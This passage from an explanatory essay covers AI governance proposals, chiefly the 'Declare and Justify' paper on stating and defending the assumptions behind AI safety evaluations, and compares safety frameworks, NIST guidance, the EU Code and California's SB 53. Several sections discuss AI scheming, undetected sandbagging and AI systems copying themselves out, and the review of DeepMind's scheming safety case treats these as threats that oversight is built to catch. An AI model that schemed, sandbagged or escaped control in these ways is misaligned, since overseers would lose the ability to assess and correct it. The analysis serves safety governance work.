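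Barnett and Thiergart would treat this as a reason to halt. Their reply is sound in that a developer's inability to show that a system is safe doesn't make the system safer, but it depends on a government being willing to enforce the rule on every competitor. Greenblatt doubts that companies would slow down on their own, and GovAI reports that Anthropic now recommends a "strong argument" for safety across the industry without committing to provide one unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led that policy's development, defends the move away from apparent promises to pause unilaterally. Even a national law might not achieve much by itself, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

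### Would a plain risk report be better?

Greenblatt thinks developers should publish risk reports instead of focusing on safety cases. A risk report would compile the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews and places where the evidence can't rule out a risk. It wouldn't have to conclude how large the risk is. Greenblatt worries that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is, especially if their company would go ahead anyway.

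Greenblatt also gives the best counterargument, that developers should bear the burden of proof. The evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. Sparse evidence suggests a pause if companies have to argue for safety, but may look like permission to continue if they only have to report risks. Greenblatt accepts that the burden should fall on developers, but expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that governments would take strong action merely because a safety case was poor.

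Clymer, quoted in the survey, also prefers risk reports in the near term, partly because they take less work and are more politically feasible. But Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly. Working on them drew Clymer's attention to failures too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur once many people use a model.

This disagreement matters less for the disclosure duty than it might seem, because a risk report would be a good place to list assumptions and admit which ones the developer can't justify. Greenblatt suggests that developers might include a safety case in the report for others to criticise, and say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. The harder disagreement is over whether a weak justification should be enough to stop development. Greenblatt may well be right about what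 governments are likely to do, but Barnett and Thiergart are arguing about what governments should do.

### How does the proposal fit with stronger measures?

Advocates of much stronger regulation could object that a disclosure duty might hinder it. Lawmakers might feel they had dealt with the problem, and experts might spend their time reviewing declarations instead of arguing for binding limits. This is speculative, and the effect could be the opposite. Published declarations would give lawmakers a record of what developers can't justify, and reviewers would already be in place if a stricter law required them.

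Barnett and Thiergart don't intend evaluations to carry the whole burden. In their companion paper, they say that evaluations should not be the main determinant of policy decisions. They admit that they have no adequate alternative, but make some preliminary recommendations:

- **Audits.** Independent auditors would get the same access as the developers, including models without safety training and the best available scaffolding. They might test a system first, then review the developer's own tests and follow up on any problems.
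- **Conservative red lines.** The thresholds would be much lower than reliable evaluations would require, and trusted outsiders could verify that developers respected them.
- **Security.** Developers would protect their systems in several layers, against state attackers, insiders and AI systems that try to copy themselves out.
- **Monitoring and research.** Developers would watch continuously for signs of misalignment, and funders would support work on safety methods that depend less on capability tests.

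If a red-line test finds danger, Barnett and Thiergart expect economic and political pressure to apply a quick, incomplete fix or to argue that evaluations are too immature to justify stopping. They want developers to stay halted until they can make a stronger and more principled case for safety. Unlike *Declare and Justify*, these recommendations do not call for a halt just because a developer's assumptions are poorly justified.

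Collman and colleagues go further and want developers to publish their risk estimates, the reliability of their safeguards and the amount of risk they are willing to accept, with an explanation of each number. If developers don't publish the estimates, Collman and colleagues want them to at least show them to auditors and regulators who have the skill to spot inadequacies and the power to halt dangerous research. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable.

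Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit frontier training runs, defined as those above 10²⁴ operations, instead of approving them case by case. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Several existing models were already slightly above the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Member states would first respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project.

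Scher and colleagues favor a limit on training compute partly because, they say, nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. *Declare and Justify* is very doubtful about forecasting for the same reason. Inspectors could check a compute limit without having to judge a developer's arguments. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so after two years a model trained at the limit could match one that would previously have needed nine times as much. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well, though they say this is normally a bad idea.

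Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that it would sacrifice some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Its restrictions would also be much harder to lift than the halt in *Declare and Justify*, which a single developer could end if it provided adequate justifications and its evaluations showed no unacceptable danger. They suggest keeping the restrictions, potentially for decades, until certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligent systems.

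## How was the paper received, and is its demand being met?

*Declare and Justify* has received little direct response. It was a workshop poster, and although some later works cite it, nobody seems to have published an extended reply. Barnett and Thiergart cite it in their own companion paper. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) cite it once in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, in a list of reasons for running an evaluation, including predicting whether future models could cause catastrophic harm. They cite it for its topic and not its argument, since Barnett and Thiergart are very doubtful that anyone can yet make such predictions.

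Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, make the fullest use of *Declare and Justify*. They propose a standard format for reporting the context of an AI evaluation, such as who the testers were, who paid them and what access they had. To decide what to include, they read 25 earlier works and scored each on nine items, giving 2 if the item was a central argument, 1 if it was minor and 0 if it was absent. *Declare and Justify* scored 2 on both stating assumptions and justifying choices. The format's three general principles are assumptions, justifications and limitations, and Staufer and colleagues cite Barnett and Thiergart among their sources for the assumptions principle.

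Of the 25 works, 23 scored 2 on assumptions, including some from 2019 and 2020. Only eight scored 2 on justification, and all eight also scored 2 on assumptions. So writing about AI evaluation already commonly called for stating assumptions, but less often for defending them. The halting rule is more distinctive, and audit cards do not include it because they are only a format for reports. A developer or regulator now asking for stated assumptions is very weak evidence that anyone there has read *Declare and Justify*.

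### What developers publish

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers. Here a score of 2 meant comprehensive coverage of an item and 1 meant minimal coverage. Twelve of the 20 reports addressed their assumptions, and none scored above 1. The published average for assumptions is 0.56, although twelve scores of 1 among 20 reports would give 0.6. The averages for justifications (1.10) and limitations (1.30) were higher, but most reports discussed these in general terms without connecting them to particular choices of method.

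Reports scored lowest on describing the testers' access and resources (0.35) and how the developer chose and paid them (0.15). Readers who don't know what access and resources the testers had can hardly judge whether they drew out the model's full capabilities. Google DeepMind's four reports averaged from 0.56 to 1.44 across all nine items, which suggests that the company had no settled standard. The scores measure how thoroughly people reported their work, not how well they did it. More than half of the reports came out before *Declare and Justify*, so they are better read as a baseline than as a response to it.

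Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at company policies instead. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, they scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and the scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Four of the criteria come fairly close to parts of the proposal:

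| Company | States assumptions behind assurance processes | Justifies elicitation as matching attackers' efforts | Has third parties vet its test methods | Halts if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 75% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| G42 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
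| Amazon | 10% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column scores frameworks on their assurance processes, which are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own even if it has dangerous capabilities. To score well, a framework has to name the technical assumptions behind those measures, such as that no sandbagging has gone undetected, and present stress tests showing that the assumptions hold. *Declare and Justify* makes very much the same demand of evaluations generally, while this criterion applies it only to safeguards against loss of control. A score of 10% means a bare acknowledgement. Google DeepMind got 50% for saying explicitly that such processes depend on assumptions, though it did not set them out for any particular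 process.

The second column is closer to evaluations, and the results are much better. It roughly covers Barnett and Thiergart's third assumption as it applies to misuse, which they thought developers might be able to justify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft go some way towards doing so. Companies do far worse on the paper's first assumption, that evaluators have considered every relevant threat vector. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process to look for unknown risks before deployment.

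These numbers probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for anything outside the frameworks, and a general policy is not the obvious place to list the assumptions behind a test of one model. Reports on individual models are a more obvious place, but Staufer and colleagues found little there. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. The Anthropic scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

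The halting scores give companies more credit than they appear to. xAI got 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta's promise to stop applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The criterion concerns a company that finds a danger and can't control it. *Declare and Justify* would also require a company to stop if its tests found no danger and it couldn't explain why that was reassuring.

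### An outside review of a safety case

Third-party review has had at least one good trial. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini's results on proxy tasks showed it lacked at least one of them. This is a claim about autonomy risk that depends on failed proxy tasks, which is the kind Barnett and Thiergart thought hardest to justify.

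*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines that safety case using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that treats an argument as complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft at the end. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked its scope and logic, made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counterarguments.

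The reviewers found several kinds of gap:

- **Undefined terms.** The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- **A weakly supported premise.** Google DeepMind assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and supported this with little more than a short analogy. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024.
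- **A stretched inference.** The test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on those tasks. They gave only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.
- **Doubts left open.** Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. It listed some possible objections itself, but did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

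The CrowdStrike example is a little weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the damage was accidental and someone planning it might have had to hide much more. But the example does show that the premise needed a proper defence. The third gap is the same inference that Barnett and Thiergart question, though the reviewers reached it in a different way.

The reviewers called Google DeepMind's safety case unusually explicit about its structure and its dependence on tests. They could not tell whether the company had used it to make a deployment decision or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Some of the gaps would be unsurprising in a research paper.

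So outsiders with only public documents can find assumptions that a developer has left unstated or undefended, which was not obvious in 2024. But the process is slow. One round took about four person-months, and the review appeared ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a developer may release a stronger model every few months. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Being selective may also help. Mukundan and colleagues would call for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives threaten credible review. Tests for catastrophic risk at a leading AI company arguably meet all three conditions, so these criteria would reduce the work mainly by excluding weaker models.

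### The American guidance

On 9 September 2024, a week before the date on MIRI's listing of the paper, MIRI (2024) commented on draft guidance about the misuse of AI models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Barnett and Thiergart were the contacts. The comment does not ask developers to list their assumptions as such, but much of it points the same way. MIRI wanted the guidance to be franker about how uncertain capability tests are, and wanted documentation to be public unless publishing it would be dangerous. It also asked for:

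- risk thresholds that independent experts could scrutinise and ideally set or approve, with numbers attached, such as at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deployment kills more than 1,000 people;
- an independently assessed safety case for the most severe risks, because nobody has a good way to tell whether a developer has crossed such a threshold;
- red lines, as firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment;
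- a record of developers' past predictions about capabilities and how accurate they were.

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, reflects some of this. It acknowledges that methods are immature and that developers may not be able to fully meet some objectives. It suggests that developers compare past risk predictions with what happened and publish regular transparency reports.

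The draft also covers most of what a developer would need to defend the three assumptions about existing models. Developers would document why they think their list of threats is complete enough, and analyse how their test tasks relate to real misuse, including the uncertainties. When interpreting results, they would allow for attackers who put more effort into the model than the testers did. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises, in its guidance on testing safeguards, that a proxy task should be at least as easy as the harmful one, which makes failure at the proxy informative.

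The second draft does little to meet the stronger requests. Developers still set their own risk tolerances, numbers are optional, and there are no firm red lines. If other safeguards are insufficient, it "may be appropriate" to change the development plan, including by delaying development. MIRI had also objected that the first draft warned about easy tests that make a safe model look dangerous, but not about easy tests that make a dangerous model look safe. The corresponding passage in the second draft still gives only the first kind of error as its example.

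The points that do match don't show that MIRI influenced the guidance, because NIST says it drew on feedback from more than 70 experts, and others may well have asked for the same things. The guidance is also voluntary, and a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still describes it as a draft.

### The rules in Europe and California

Two sets of rules have more force. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, became law two months later. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories to the Code must give the EU's AI Office their own safety frameworks, which must meet set criteria, while large developers in California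 must publish theirs and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate them.

| | *Declare and Justify* | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | A list of the assumptions behind each safety claim | No list, but developers report foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold | No such duty |
| Justification | A defence of every assumption | A detailed case that the model's risks are acceptable, including safety margins | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
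| Outside review | Experts review the assumptions and their defence | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used third parties |
| Halting | If tests show danger or the defence is inadequate | Developers go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable | No duty to halt |

The Code comes much closer to the proposal. It requires developers to say when their justification would stop holding, which forces them to state at least some of their assumptions, though vague ones would probably be enough. Their safety margins must also allow for the possibility that testers failed to elicit all of a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart wanted publication by default, but most of this information goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

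Under the Code, the developer decides whether to halt by judging its own model against its own criteria. The European Commission can check some of this, because the AI Act lets it evaluate models itself. In April, Uuk (2026) responded to the Commission's draft rules for these evaluations in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but this power does not cover training or internal use.

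SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It holds developers to what they have promised, which gives them a reason to promise little in the document that the law covers. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its voluntary policy instead because that policy was more comprehensive. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a single framework for both California and the EU, while its older Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Some of the two companies' safety commitments may now sit outside the documents that regulators enforce, though neither company has necessarily weakened anything by doing this.

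California could still move closer to the paper's demand on outside review. OpenAI has announced support for two state bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. SB 53's coverage may be a bigger problem. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer. If the law counts operations the way Kaplan does, some of the most capable models fall outside its definition.
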